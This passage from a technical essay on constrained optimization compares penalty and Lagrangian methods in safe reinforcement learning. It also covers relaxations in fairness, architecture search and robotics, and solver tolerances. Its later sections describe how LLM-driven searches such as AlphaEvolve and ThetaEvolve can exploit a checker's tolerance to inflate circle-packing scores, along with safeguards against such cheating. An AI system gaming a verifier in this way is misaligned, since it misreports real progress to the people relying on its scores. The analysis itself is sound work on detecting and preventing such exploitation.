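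They also tested a classifier that had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They trained it with 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest weights left the average between roughly 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 percent or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 reached the target, with 84 percent accuracy compared with 74 percent for the closest fixed penalty. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good weight between 1 and 2.15. However, trying each weight takes a full training run, while adjusting the multiplier added only about 5 percent to the time of one run.

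### Early measurements in simulated robots

Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalties on the circle-running robot as well. A weight of 1 produced policies that collected high rewards and massive costs. A weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. Their own method, CPO, computes a new multiplier from scratch at every update and comes with a guarantee that the next policy's expected cost is at most

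d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far one update can move the policy, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. The guarantee is loose, permitting an excess of 1,400 times ε at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. In the paper's experiments, CPO nevertheless kept costs close to the limit, more consistently than the Lagrangian method.

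The Safety Gym experiments reversed that ranking. Ray and colleagues trained three robots on three tasks at two levels of difficulty, with three runs for each of the 18 combinations and a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They scaled the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, had a reward of 1 and an excess cost of 1. CPO earned 0.78 of PPO's reward but still had 0.59 of its excess cost, which they attribute to approximation errors. Their version of CPO left out a learned failure predictor that the original experiments had used. PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier cut the excess cost to 0.026 and the reward to 0.24. On the four-legged robot its reward was 0.0, so it satisfied the constraint without making progress on the task.

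### Results from 2026

Tomilin and colleagues repeated the comparison at a much larger scale. They used eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, ran each method ten times for 500 million steps, and again set the budget at 25. Their fixed-penalty method subtracts the cost, with a weight of 1, from the reward. P3O raises its penalty weight while costs exceed the budget, and FOCOPS combines a multiplier with limits on how far each update moves the policy. "Best safe reward" counts the settings in which a method earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within budget.

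| Method | Settings within budget (of 24) | Highest average cost | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 418.0 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 25.3 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with damping | 19 | 26.5 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 29.0 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 32.5 | 6 |

Counting the settings within budget exaggerates the differences between the adaptive methods. The damped multiplier exceeded the budget in five settings, but never by more than 1.5 units. When the fixed penalty exceeded the budget, its average cost was at least 33.8.

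With a fixed penalty weight of 1, the average cost was 0.4 on one task and 418 on another, and the high costs had more than one cause. In the hardest version of a task where a humanoid robot must move under a low ceiling, the fixed penalty gave a reward of 3,754 at a cost of 57.5, while P3O gave 2,753 at a cost of 5.4. The violation gained about 19 units of reward per unit of added cost, so a weight of 1 was far too low to deter it. The cost of 418 came from a task in which a robot pushes a block to a moving goal. There the fixed penalty earned a reward of 39.5, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 5.8 at a cost of 24.9. Switching to the PPO-Lagrangian policy would lose 34 units of reward and reduce the cost by 393, so a weight of 1 was high enough to favor it, but training with the fixed penalty never found the better policy.

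The safety constraint alone does not explain PPO-Lagrangian's low rewards either. On the hardest navigation task, it earned a reward of 7.0 with a constraint cost of 18.8, while P3O earned 56.0 with a cost of 23.5, also within budget. On the easiest block-pushing task, tightening PPO's standard limit on update size raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81 and kept its cost within budget.

These figures describe final policies. During training on the humanoid speed-limit task, both Lagrangian versions and P3O went over the budget, although all three ended within it. P3O's average excess over the whole run was larger than the budget. The damped multiplier accumulated less excess than the plain one on every task where either exceeded the budget. Going over budget during training hardly matters for a robot that learns in a simulator, but it could matter more than the final score for one that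 learns among people. Even if the final policy stays within budget in tests, methods of this type give no formal guarantee and can still fail catastrophically in use, as Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) note in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*.

### Should the designer just raise the penalty?

If the weight is too low, as under the ceiling, raising it is the right fix. In other cases, raising it gives poor results. Tomilin and colleagues tried three penalties in PPOSauté, a method that includes the remaining safety budget in the policy's input. On the easiest navigation task, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 barely changed the average cost, from 93.6 to 92.8. Raising it to 20 cut the cost to 12.2, but the reported reward fell from 34.6 to −11.2. The penalty itself may account for part of that fall, since the reported reward on another task went to −135 even though its task reward,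 by formula, cannot be negative.

A high starting value for the multiplier has similar effects. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in their simplest tasks, the policies satisfied the constraint but earned substantially less reward. A multiplier that grows quickly can also destabilize training, because it scales up the policy updates. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) attributes exploding gradients and oscillating behavior in two Lagrangian methods for self-driving vehicles to this effect, though its results come from only one random seed per model.

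The extreme case is a budget of zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses it to seek policies that almost surely never violate the constraint, since a nonnegative cost can average zero only if violations have zero probability. But C − d is then never negative, so the multiplier can rise and never fall. No policy can satisfy the constraint with room to spare, so a finite multiplier may not exist, as with x² ≤ 0. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), Lagrangian methods became unstable and failed to earn a reasonable reward when the Safety Gym budget went from 25 to 0. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, found that CPO and Lagrangian methods struggled to eliminate violations even with a budget of zero.

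### Where penalties are the right tool

Penalties remain popular because they can guide an optimizer back toward valid solutions and they fit into ordinary training code. A penalty that grows with the overlap in a packing has a slope that leads back toward valid packings, which is missing when a checker gives every invalid packing the same score. Ramirez and colleagues grant that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. A designer can also train with a penalty and still apply a strict check to the final solution.

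The choice between a fixed penalty and a stated limit should depend on whether the requirement has a level at which it is met. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually do, and that going further below the limit adds little. For these requirements, lowering the weight of a fixed penalty relaxes the rule but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone who reads a stated limit can see that it has changed from 25 to 35. Other quantities have no natural limit. Several tasks in the 2026 benchmark subtract a small penalty for large motor commands, because less effort is better but no particular amount is forbidden. In these tasks, the designer wants the optimizer to trade extra motor effort for speed.

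## Relaxed formulations: a larger set put in place of the constraint

In the strict sense, a relaxation allows every solution of the original problem along with new ones, as the area rule for the circles did. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a smooth substitute that allows some new solutions but excludes some old ones.

Tightening a solver's tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ usually brings its answer closer to the true solution of the problem it was given. If that problem is a relaxation, the added precision doesn't remove any difference between its solution and that of the original problem.

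### Half a guard at every corner

Suppose three corridors form a triangle, and a guard at a corner can watch both corridors that meet there. One guard leaves the opposite corridor unwatched, so watching all three takes two guards. This is a small case of the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that includes at least one end of every line. Each corner has a variable x, which is 1 if the corner has a guard and 0 if it doesn't. Each corridor adds the constraint that the x values at its two ends sum to at least 1.

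The relaxation lets each xᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. Half a guard at each corner then satisfies all three constraints, for a total of 1.5 guards. No relaxed solution uses fewer, because adding up the three constraints counts each corner twice and gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. Changing the solver's tolerance will not close the gap between 1.5 and 2, the minimum with whole guards.

The ratio between the true and relaxed optimum is 4/3 here, and its worst value over all instances of a problem is the integrality gap. When a corridor joins every pair of n corners, the relaxation can place half a guard at each corner, for a total of n/2. With whole guards, n − 1 are needed, because two empty corners would leave the corridor between them unwatched. The ratio is therefore 2 − 2/n, which approaches 2 as n grows.

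The relaxed answer is still useful as a bound and as a starting point for rounding. Guards come in whole numbers, so a lower bound of 1.5 means that one guard is not enough. Rounding places a guard at every corner where x is at least 1/2. Two numbers below 1/2 cannot add up to 1, so every corridor has a guard. Rounding at most doubles each x, so it uses at most twice as many guards as the relaxed optimum, and therefore at most twice as many as the true one. In the triangle it places three guards, one more than necessary.

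A guarantee for the relaxed solution doesn't carry over to the rounded one without a further argument. *ASTRA* (2026) presents a method for choosing links between satellites and proves a limit on the accumulated loss of its relaxed decisions. When each link must be either on or off, the limit needs an extra term for the total distance that rounding moves the decisions, and that term can grow in proportion to the number of time steps.

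Some relaxations have no gap, though this can depend on what they average. *Optimal Control of Scalar Diffusions with Finite Action Sets* (2026) studies a controller with a few settings, each with its own drift and random noise. Allowing mixtures that average the noise variances leaves the best achievable value unchanged, because rapid switching between real settings has the same effect. Averaging the noise amplitudes instead describes a different system. For example, switching equally between settings with amplitudes of 1 and 3 gives a variance of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, while a hypothetical setting with the average amplitude of 2 has a variance of 4.

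### Fair on average scores, unfair in decisions

Suppose a lender's classifier gives each applicant a score f(x) and approves everyone who scores above zero. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates for two groups. Approval rates are computed from counts of approved applicants, and a tiny change to the classifier usually changes nobody's decision. The gradient of the constraint is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to reduce the gap between the groups.

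*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) introduced a smooth substitute that in effect compares the two groups' average scores. These averages can match even when the decisions are unfair. Suppose nine applicants in group A score 1 and one scores −9, while nine in group B score −1 and one scores 9. Both groups average 0, so the substitute measures no unfairness, but the classifier approves 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. Adding the same number to every score can also change who gets approved without affecting the substitute.

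Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, measured how much this matters on six real datasets. In one test, classifiers used 38 other attributes of a celebrity photograph to predict whether the person was smiling, and the two groups were men and women. The table gives results for linear models. The last two methods use the true constraint during training.

| Method | Gap in average scores | Gap in positive predictions | Error rate |
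|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Equal average scores | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| SearchFair | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Training against the substitute nearly eliminated the gap in average scores but removed only a sixth of the gap in predictions. The substitute is a relaxation only in a loose sense, because the classifiers with fair predictions violate it badly and strict enforcement would have excluded them.

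How the substitute fails also depends on how flexible the classifier is. On census income data, a linear model trained with the substitute reduced the true gap from 0.25 to 0 by predicting nearly the same thing for everyone. With a more flexible model, the gap fell only from 0.21 to 0.20. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can satisfy the substitute by changing the scores of a few selected people by a large amount, with little loss of accuracy. Choosing the training settings by measured fairness helped the substitutes greatly, except with linear models on the celebrity photographs.

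*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) introduces the proxy-Lagrangian method. A Lagrangian method needs the slope of the constraint to change the classifier, but only the size of the violation, which a program can count, to adjust the multiplier. The proxy-Lagrangian method therefore uses a smooth substitute to change the classifier and the true constraint to set the multiplier. The substitute must be an upper bound on the true violation so that, unlike the average-score substitute in the lending example, it fails whenever the true constraint fails and provides a slope to follow. Once the true constraint holds, the multiplier stops rising, even if the stricter substitute still fails.

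In theory, the result nearly satisfies the true constraint and scores about as well as the best solution that satisfies the substitute. This guarantee applies to a random mixture of at most m + 1 classifiers for m constraints, and holds on average over the mixture. A lender using the mixture might treat two identical applicants differently. The method can also output a single classifier, but the guarantee does not cover it.

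Lohaus and colleagues' method, SearchFair, turns the relaxed constraint into a penalty and searches for the penalty weight at which the true gap between groups is zero. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with the weight. So if one weight produces a model that favors group A and another produces one that favors group B, some weight in between produces a model that favors neither, and halving the interval ten times gets close to that weight.

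### Networks that work only as mixtures

Neural architecture search automates the choice of operations inside a neural network, such as a convolution or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. Trying every combination would take too much computation. Differentiable architecture search, or DARTS, instead runs all the candidate operations at each connection and takes a weighted average of their outputs. Gradient descent trains the weights, and the program then keeps only the operations with the largest weights.

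The accuracy lost in this last step is called the discretization gap. In *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020), a DARTS mixture classified 87.87 percent of validation images correctly before the deletion and 10.34 percent after it, about as good as guessing among ten classes. The standard procedure then retrains the remaining network, so 10.34 percent is not its final accuracy. But the search was guided by the score of the mixture, which nobody intended to use. *DNAD* (2025) points out that the weights stay spread out because each operation contributes to the mixture, so the mixture is more accurate when it keeps them all.

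Zela, Elsken and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) that the final choice can be poor even after retraining. They added an operation to the search space that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS selected it for five of eight positions. In a small search space where they had already evaluated all 81 architectures, DARTS got close to the best one, but after about epoch 40 its choices became worse, although the mixture's validation error did not. They found that late in the search the mixture tends to settle where the loss curves sharply, so moving the weights to a single operation raises the loss steeply. Stopping the search when the curvature rose cut the test error in the noise experiment from 6.95 to 4.17 percent.

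More recent work studies the gap in logic gate networks, which classify images using only gates such as AND and OR and are therefore very fast to run. Each gate computes one of 16 functions of two inputs, and training mixes the 16 as DARTS mixes operations. The gates have no parameters of their own, so the network can't be retrained after discretization to hide the gap.

Picking the largest weight can go wrong even for a single gate. In an example from *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), a gate has weight 0.4 on "output A", 0.3 on "output B" and 0.3 on "A or B". For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the mixture outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. These outputs are closest to those of "A or B", but picking the largest weight selects "output A".

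Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that the problem can persist even when every gate is nearly certain. In one version of the construction, the network has 1,000 gates and outputs 0.64 times the sum of their values. Each gate puts weight 0.999 on "always 0" and 0.001 on "always 1", so the gate values sum to 1 and the output is 0.64. If the correct label is 1 in 64 percent of cases, no constant output has a lower squared error. Rounding sets every gate to 0, which lowers the output to 0 and raises the squared error by 0.41. Setting any one gate to 1 and the rest to 0 would have kept the output at exactly 0.64.

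Gerlach also distinguishes the discretization gap from the distance between the rounded network and the best discrete one. A network can lose nothing in rounding and still be far from the best. The discretization gap does not always shrink as networks grow. In *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026), which uses gates with three possible values, the gap was 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points for small networks, 14.1 for medium ones and 3.7 for the largest.

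### Gray material and checkerboards

Engineers use topology optimization to decide which parts of a block to cut away while keeping the rest as stiff as possible. A program divides the block into small square elements, each of which should be solid or empty. The relaxation allows each element to have any density ρ between 0 and 1.

If the program assumes that stiffness is proportional to density, designs with intermediate densities (known as gray) can score very well. Suppose a row of ten elements connects a wall to a load, and there is enough material to fill five. Any arrangement of solid and empty elements leaves a gap in the row, so it has no stiffness, but ten elements of density 0.5 form a rod half as stiff as a solid one. This design can be built if the part is a flat sheet that can be made in any thickness, because density then stands for thickness, but not if every point must be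 solid or empty.

The usual remedy makes stiffness proportional to ρ³. Gray material at half density then provides an eighth of the stiffness for half the weight, so it is rarely worth using. The optimizer can still use it, however, and in the row of ten, an eighth of the stiffness is better than none.

Optimized designs also tend to contain checkerboards, in which solid and empty elements alternate and the solid ones touch only at their corners. A real checkerboard structure would have almost no stiffness. The most common type of element, however, defines movement only at its four corners and interpolates between them, so two solid elements that share a corner are firmly connected in the model. When a load stretches the checkerboard evenly, the forces from the two solid elements at each shared corner cancel, and every solid element stretches just as it would in a solid sheet. The checkerboard's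 computed stiffness is half that of a solid sheet at half the weight, so its stiffness per unit weight is the same.

The ρ³ rule, which discourages gray, gives uniform gray of the same weight only an eighth of the stiffness of solid material, so checkerboards look four times as stiff as gray. A test for intermediate densities wouldn't catch them, because every element is exactly solid or empty. The error is in the mechanical model, which is too coarse to represent a corner contact. Engineers fix it by using elements with more nodes, or a filter that replaces each density with an average over its neighbors. The filter turns a fine checkerboard into gray, which has low stiffness under the ρ³ rule.

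### Pushing without touching

A robot hand can push a box only while touching it. If φ is the distance between them and γ is the contact force, then

φ ≥ 0, γ ≥ 0 and φγ = 0

The last equation, called a complementarity condition, requires at least one of the two to be zero. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that including this condition in a planning problem lets the optimizer determine when contact should happen, so the designer doesn't have to schedule it.

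The exact condition is hard to optimize. A hand one centimeter from the box exerts no force, so a slight change in its path has no effect on the box and gives the optimizer no slope to follow. No solution makes φγ less than 0, so Slater's condition fails, as it did for x² ≤ 0. Planners therefore often relax the condition. *Contact-Implicit Trajectory Optimization using Orthogonal Collocation* (2018) does so with a small positive number ε, which for a single contact amounts to φγ ≤ ε. If moving the box takes 5 newtons and ε is 0.01 newton-meters, the hand can push from 2 millimeters away. The planned motion completes the task, but a robot that follows it exactly never touches the box. *Tuning-Free Contact-Implicit Trajectory Optimization* (2020) calls such forces "virtual forces".

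Other planners treat the contact as a stiff spring, which allows the bodies to overlap. With a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per meter, a foot carrying 500 newtons sinks 5 millimeters into the floor. Raising the stiffness tenfold reduces this to half a millimeter but makes the optimization more ill-conditioned. A little overlap can represent the compression of a rubber sole, while force at a distance has no such physical interpretation in ordinary pushing.

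Softened contact is still common. According to *IMPACT* (2026), softening makes derivatives smoother but represents rigid contact less faithfully, which can harm the robot's performance when it carries out the plan. The paper's method keeps the exact contact condition and handles it with an augmented Lagrangian.

### Closing the gap

A tighter relaxation excludes some of the false solutions and keeps all the real ones. In the triangle, every real solution satisfies x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. Adding this constraint rules out the half-guards and raises the relaxed answer to 2. In larger networks, a gap can remain. In a network of 100 corners, each joined to every other by a corridor, adding the same constraint for every triangle raises the relaxed answer from 50 to 66.7, but the true answer is 99. A single constraint on all 100 corners would close the gap, but general networks can contain far too many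 fully connected groups to list a constraint for each.

A fairness substitute can follow the true count more closely too. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) replaces each score with tanh(c × max(0, f(x))), which never exceeds 1, so one extreme applicant can no longer offset nine others. In the lending example with c = 1, the substitute gap rises from 0 to 0.59, much closer to the true gap of 0.8. A larger c brings the substitute gap closer still but flattens the slope for applicants with high scores.

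Penalizing in-between values keeps the relaxation but raises the objective value of fractional solutions. For the triangle, suppose each corner adds a penalty of c × x(1 − x). Three half-guards then total 1.5 + 0.75c, so two whole guards, which total 2, are better once c exceeds 2/3. But if c is above 1, gradient descent that starts from three whole guards stays there, because slightly reducing any one of them adds more penalty than it saves. *AAC* (2026), on compressing data for route planning, similarly notes that its own relaxation contains a true discrete optimum but is still not easy to optimize.

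*Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* penalizes the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one operation has all the weight. The penalty starts small so that the network can learn before the weights concentrate on one operation, and the network loses much less accuracy at the deletion step. But the penalty measures only how concentrated the weights are, and Gerlach's 1,000 gates round badly even though each has almost all its weight on one function. Across layers of two networks in Gerlach's experiments, a gate's entropy had a rank correlation of 0.02 to 0.45 with the actual effect of fixing the gate to its highest-weighted function. An estimate based on the slope of the task's loss had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.99.

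Annealing starts with a loose relaxation and tightens it in stages. The 2018 contact planner solves a series of problems with smaller and smaller ε. At ε = 0.000001, the hand must come within 0.0002 millimeters of the box to push with 5 newtons, so the relaxation now amounts to a numerical tolerance. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026), a temperature setting plays the same role as ε in choosing the connections between gates. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 changes weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001. Early stages give the search a slope to follow and later stages remove the false solutions, but the search may not recover from a bad early choice.

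The most direct remedy is to score the rounded solution itself during the search. The straight-through method computes the network's output with the discrete choices and treats them as soft only when computing slopes. This biases the slopes, as *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) notes, but the score is that of the real network. The proxy-Lagrangian method likewise uses the soft version only for slopes. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) combined the straight-through method with random noise in the choice of gates. The ordinary method lost about 3 percent of accuracy in discretization, and theirs reduced this gap by 98 percent. Each training step took about 5 percent longer, but training as a whole was up to 4.5 times faster. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026), training uses exactly the circuit that runs afterward,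 so discretization loses no accuracy.

In Gerlach's tests, a simple version of this remedy worked about as well as a more elaborate one. On one network, fixing all gates at once two-thirds of the way through training gave a final accuracy of 66.4 percent, compared with 64.6 percent for discretizing only at the end. A schedule that fixed each gate when the estimated effect was favorable reached 66.3 percent. Most of the benefit seems to come simply from doing some training on the discrete network.

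However, the method with the smallest gap does not always give the best result. *PEML* (2026), which searches for ways to adapt language models to several tasks, measured gaps of 0.7 for an ordinary mixture, 0.6 for a mixture with random noise and 1.1 for the straight-through method, but the noisy mixture had a lower final accuracy than the ordinary one. According to the survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), training every candidate network separately is safest, but this gives up the computation the relaxation saves. A common compromise is to search with the relaxation and then briefly train the top-ranked candidates as real networks.

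## Numerical tolerance in solvers and mathematical search

Even a program that works on the original problem rather than a relaxation can't always tell whether a constraint holds. Computers usually store numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest. The computed sum of 0.1 and 0.2 is slightly above 0.3, so a check of x + y ≤ 0.3 with no tolerance rejects x = 0.1 and y = 0.2. Rounding can also hide a violation. The number 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1, so it passes a check that it is at most 1.

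Solver tolerances are much larger than rounding errors. The usual tolerance for ordinary constraints, called the feasibility tolerance, is 10⁻⁶, about ten billion times the rounding error in a number near 1. Some of this margin allows for errors that build up over long calculations. The rest is there because most solvers approach a solution step by step and have to stop once they are close enough. An optimizer can exploit whatever part of the feasibility tolerance numerical errors don't use up. The same is true of the integrality tolerance, which applies to whole-number variables.

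### A switch that is almost off

In Gurobi's example of the unbuilt facility, the yes-or-no variable y limits production x through the constraint

x ≤ 1,000,000 × y

Modelers call this a big-M constraint, after the large constant M on the right. An example with prices shows why a solver would end up with y slightly above 0. Suppose a firm needs 8 units of a product, and can either buy them for $100 each or open a factory for $50,000 and make them for nothing. The right answer is to buy all 8 for $800.

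Most solvers begin by letting y take any value between 0 and 1. Each unit from the factory then needs only 0.000001 of y, which costs 5 cents and saves $100. The relaxed solution makes all 8 units with y = 0.000008, at a total cost of 40 cents. Normally the solver would notice the fractional y and go on to examine y = 0 and y = 1 separately. But under Gurobi's default integrality tolerance of 0.00001, a value of 0.000008 counts as 0. The solver stops and reports a plan that makes 8 units in a closed factory for 40 cents. (In a model this small, a good solver would notice that x never needs to exceed 8 and lower M by itself. In larger models it often can't.)

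The leak can reach M times the integrality tolerance, which is 10 units here. Dividing the constraint by a million would let the feasibility tolerance add one more unit. Gurobi's manual calls the effect "trickle flow". The solver finds the leak just by solving the relaxation.

The best fix is a smaller M. If the factory could never make more than 500 units, M = 500 excludes no valid plans and reduces the leak to 0.005 units. Cautious modelers choose a large M because one that is too small would forbid valid plans. Tightening the integrality tolerance to 10⁻⁹ also helps, though it can slow the solver. To check whether a finished plan depends on the leak, one can round y to the nearest whole number, fix it there, and solve again for the other variables. In the example, this raises the cost from 40 cents to $800.

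### Distances that only look equal

Tolerances cause more trouble when the goal is an exact relation, such as four equal distances or seven objects that all touch. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't confirm exact equality, so a program has to accept near equality, which may be much easier to reach. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this difficulty in several of the 67 problems they gave to AlphaEvolve.

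Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance. A near miss can be built from an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 by replacing each corner with four points, spaced s apart along a short arc of the circle centered on the previous corner. The 12 points form a convex polygon, and each has four others whose distances from it differ by at most about 2.25s², or about two parts in a million when s = 0.001. A checker with any fixed tolerance would accept this near miss as a counterexample if s were small enough.

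To discourage such constructions, Georgiev and colleagues scaled each polygon to a diameter of 1 and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. In the 12-point example, the shortest side is s and the error shrinks in proportion to s², so the ratio stays about the same however tightly the points cluster. Dividing by the side without squaring it would still have rewarded clustering. The paper presents the rule as a safeguard against "naive attempts to cheat" by moving points very close together or very far apart, but doesn't describe a run in which one succeeded. Under this rule, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, which mathematicians already knew existed, but none with four.

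A problem about touching cylinders needed a different safeguard. Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai proved that seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another, but whether eight can is still open. Two such cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so AlphaEvolve minimized the sum of (2 − distance)² over all pairs. The formula for the distance between two lines divides by the sine of the angle between them. If that angle is 10⁻¹⁵, rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ in the directions are a tenth of its size, and the computed distance can be badly wrong. Georgiev and colleagues required all the contacts to lie inside a box with sides of length 100, to stop the search from exploiting this error with nearly parallel cylinders. For example, if two axes go from 10 apart to 2 apart over a length of 100, they converge with a slope of 0.08, which double precision handles easily.

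With seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve got the sum down to about 10⁻²³, which puts every distance within about 3 × 10⁻¹² of 2. With eight, it never got below 0.003, an average miss of roughly 0.01 per pair. This difference is plausible because n cylinders have 4n − 6 adjustable numbers, not counting those that move or turn the whole arrangement, and must meet n(n − 1)/2 contact conditions. Seven cylinders have 22 numbers for 21 conditions, while eight have only 26 for 28. Neither result is a proof, since a rigorous argument is still needed to show that an exact solution lies near the one found for seven, and the search for eight may have missed a solution.

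For some problems, restricting the candidates avoids the difficulties caused by rounding. To count how often points lie on lines, Georgiev and colleagues initially allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so that a program could test every case exactly. This excludes some arrangements of points and lines that don't fit on such a grid. In a search for sets of points that contain no convex polygon of a given size, they gave a score of minus infinity to any set in which two points were too close together or three formed a triangle with too small an area. That rule may reject some valid sets, but it also rejects sets whose validity could depend on rounding.

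### The record for 26 circles

When the goal is to pack 26 circles in a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii, a checker's tolerance can increase the score by a predictable amount. If the checker lets any two circles overlap by up to d and any circle stick out of the square by up to d, the achievable sum rises by at least 13d. Adding d/2 to every radius in a valid packing adds 13d to the sum, and the checker still accepts the result because circles that touched each other overlap by only d and circles that touched a side stick out by only d/2.

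Each side of the square still has d/2 of unused tolerance, so an optimizer can enlarge the whole packing by a factor of 1 + d around the center of the square before adding to the radii. This adds d times the original sum S. Reversing both steps turns any accepted packing into a valid one, so no accepted packing can gain more. If S is the best valid sum, the tolerance raises the maximum accepted sum by exactly (13 + S)d. With S near 2.636, that is about 15.6d, or 0.0000156 when d is 0.000001.

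For comparison, Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, provides a packing that needs no tolerance at all. A file lists the centers and radii to 50 decimal places, and the checking program treats each decimal as an exact fraction. It tests for overlap with

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

which avoids square roots, so whole-number arithmetic is enough. There are four conditions for each circle to stay in the square and one for each of the 325 pairs, 429 in all. The packing agrees with the best one listed by Packomania, a website that keeps records of this kind.

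| Packing | Tolerance | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, as published | 0 | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve, strict rerun | 0 | 2.63597770931 |
| ShinkaEvolve, after shrinking | 0 | 2.635982839 |
| Agarwal, exact fractions | 0 | 2.6359830849 |
| ShinkaEvolve, as found | 0.000001 | 2.635983099 |
| ThetaEvolve, best run | 0.000001 | 2.6359857 |
| Exact packing, enlarged to use the whole tolerance | 0.000001 | 2.6359987 |

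The published accounts disagree about ShinkaEvolve's score as well as its tolerance. Wang and colleagues give the score as 2.63598283 in their main table and 2.635983283 in an appendix. The first is the sum after shrinking, cut to eight decimals, and the second looks like the same number with an extra 3. The tolerance was probably 10⁻⁶, because Lange and colleagues took their checker from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve that uses this value. The exact tolerance makes no difference to this packing, because the shrinkage that repaired it was so small that no two circles could have overlapped by more than 2 × 10⁻⁸.

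ShinkaEvolve's packing as found exceeds the exact one by 0.000000014, or by 0.0000002 if the appendix figure is right. The tolerance easily accounts for either amount, but not for the lead of 0.00012 over AlphaEvolve's published packing, which is nearly eight times the most that a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could add. That lead is real but is weak evidence that ShinkaEvolve searches better. Georgiev and colleagues explain that they had truncated the values in their published packing because earlier records gave only three decimals. A brief later run of AlphaEvolve surpassed the refinements that others had published in the meantime.

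The tolerance matters more when Wang and colleagues compare their own runs. ThetaEvolve can train its language model by reinforcement learning during the search or leave it unchanged. The best run with training scored 2.6359857, and the best without it scored 2.6359834. Both scores exceed the exact record by less than the tolerance can add to a score, so the higher one may only reflect a packing that used more of the permitted overlap. The averages over three runs were 2.6359840 with training and 2.6359541 without. The difference, 0.00003, is about twice what the tolerance can add, so at least part of it must come from better packings.

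There is still a good reason to search with a tolerance. In the strict rerun, ShinkaEvolve needed more samples and ended about 0.000005 below the packing that it had found with a tolerance and then shrunk. The record packing has 78 contacts, and a numerical solver will usually leave some of the touching circles slightly overlapping and others slightly apart. If each contact independently had a 50% chance of becoming an overlap, the chance of having no overlaps would be about 3 in 10²⁴. A strict checker rejects a packing with any overlap, even if a tiny reduction in the radii would repair it. Lange and colleagues conclude that a search can use the relaxed problem as long as someone repairs the result afterward.

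Nobody knows whether 2.6359830849 is the largest possible sum of the radii. Comparing the total area of the circles with that of the square gives an upper bound of 2.8768, which Agarwal lowers to 2.7169. The remaining gap is about 5,000 times the amount that a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ adds to the sum.

### Tightening first and repairing afterward

A solver that exploits its tolerance can be useful if the modeler leaves room for the violation in advance. Berthold and colleagues observed this behavior in nonlinear solvers and had to account for it because some of their improvements to packing records were about as small as the usual tolerance of 10⁻⁶. For most runs, they lowered the tolerance to 10⁻⁸. They also tightened the constraints so that a solution violating them by the permitted amount would still satisfy the original ones. Finally, they adjusted the solution in high-precision arithmetic to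 recover the margin lost by tightening.

For circles, the adjustment keeps the centers fixed. A program finds the largest amount by which all the radii can grow together without breaking a constraint. It then enlarges the circles one at a time, from smallest to largest, stopping each 10⁻¹⁵ short of its nearest obstacle as a safety margin. With 32 circles, requiring an extra 10⁻⁸ of distance everywhere lowers the best sum of the radii by only about 0.0000002, and the adjustment then recovers most of that. By comparison, the solvers improved on AlphaEvolve's 32-circle packing by 0.0016, from 2.93794 to 2.93957.

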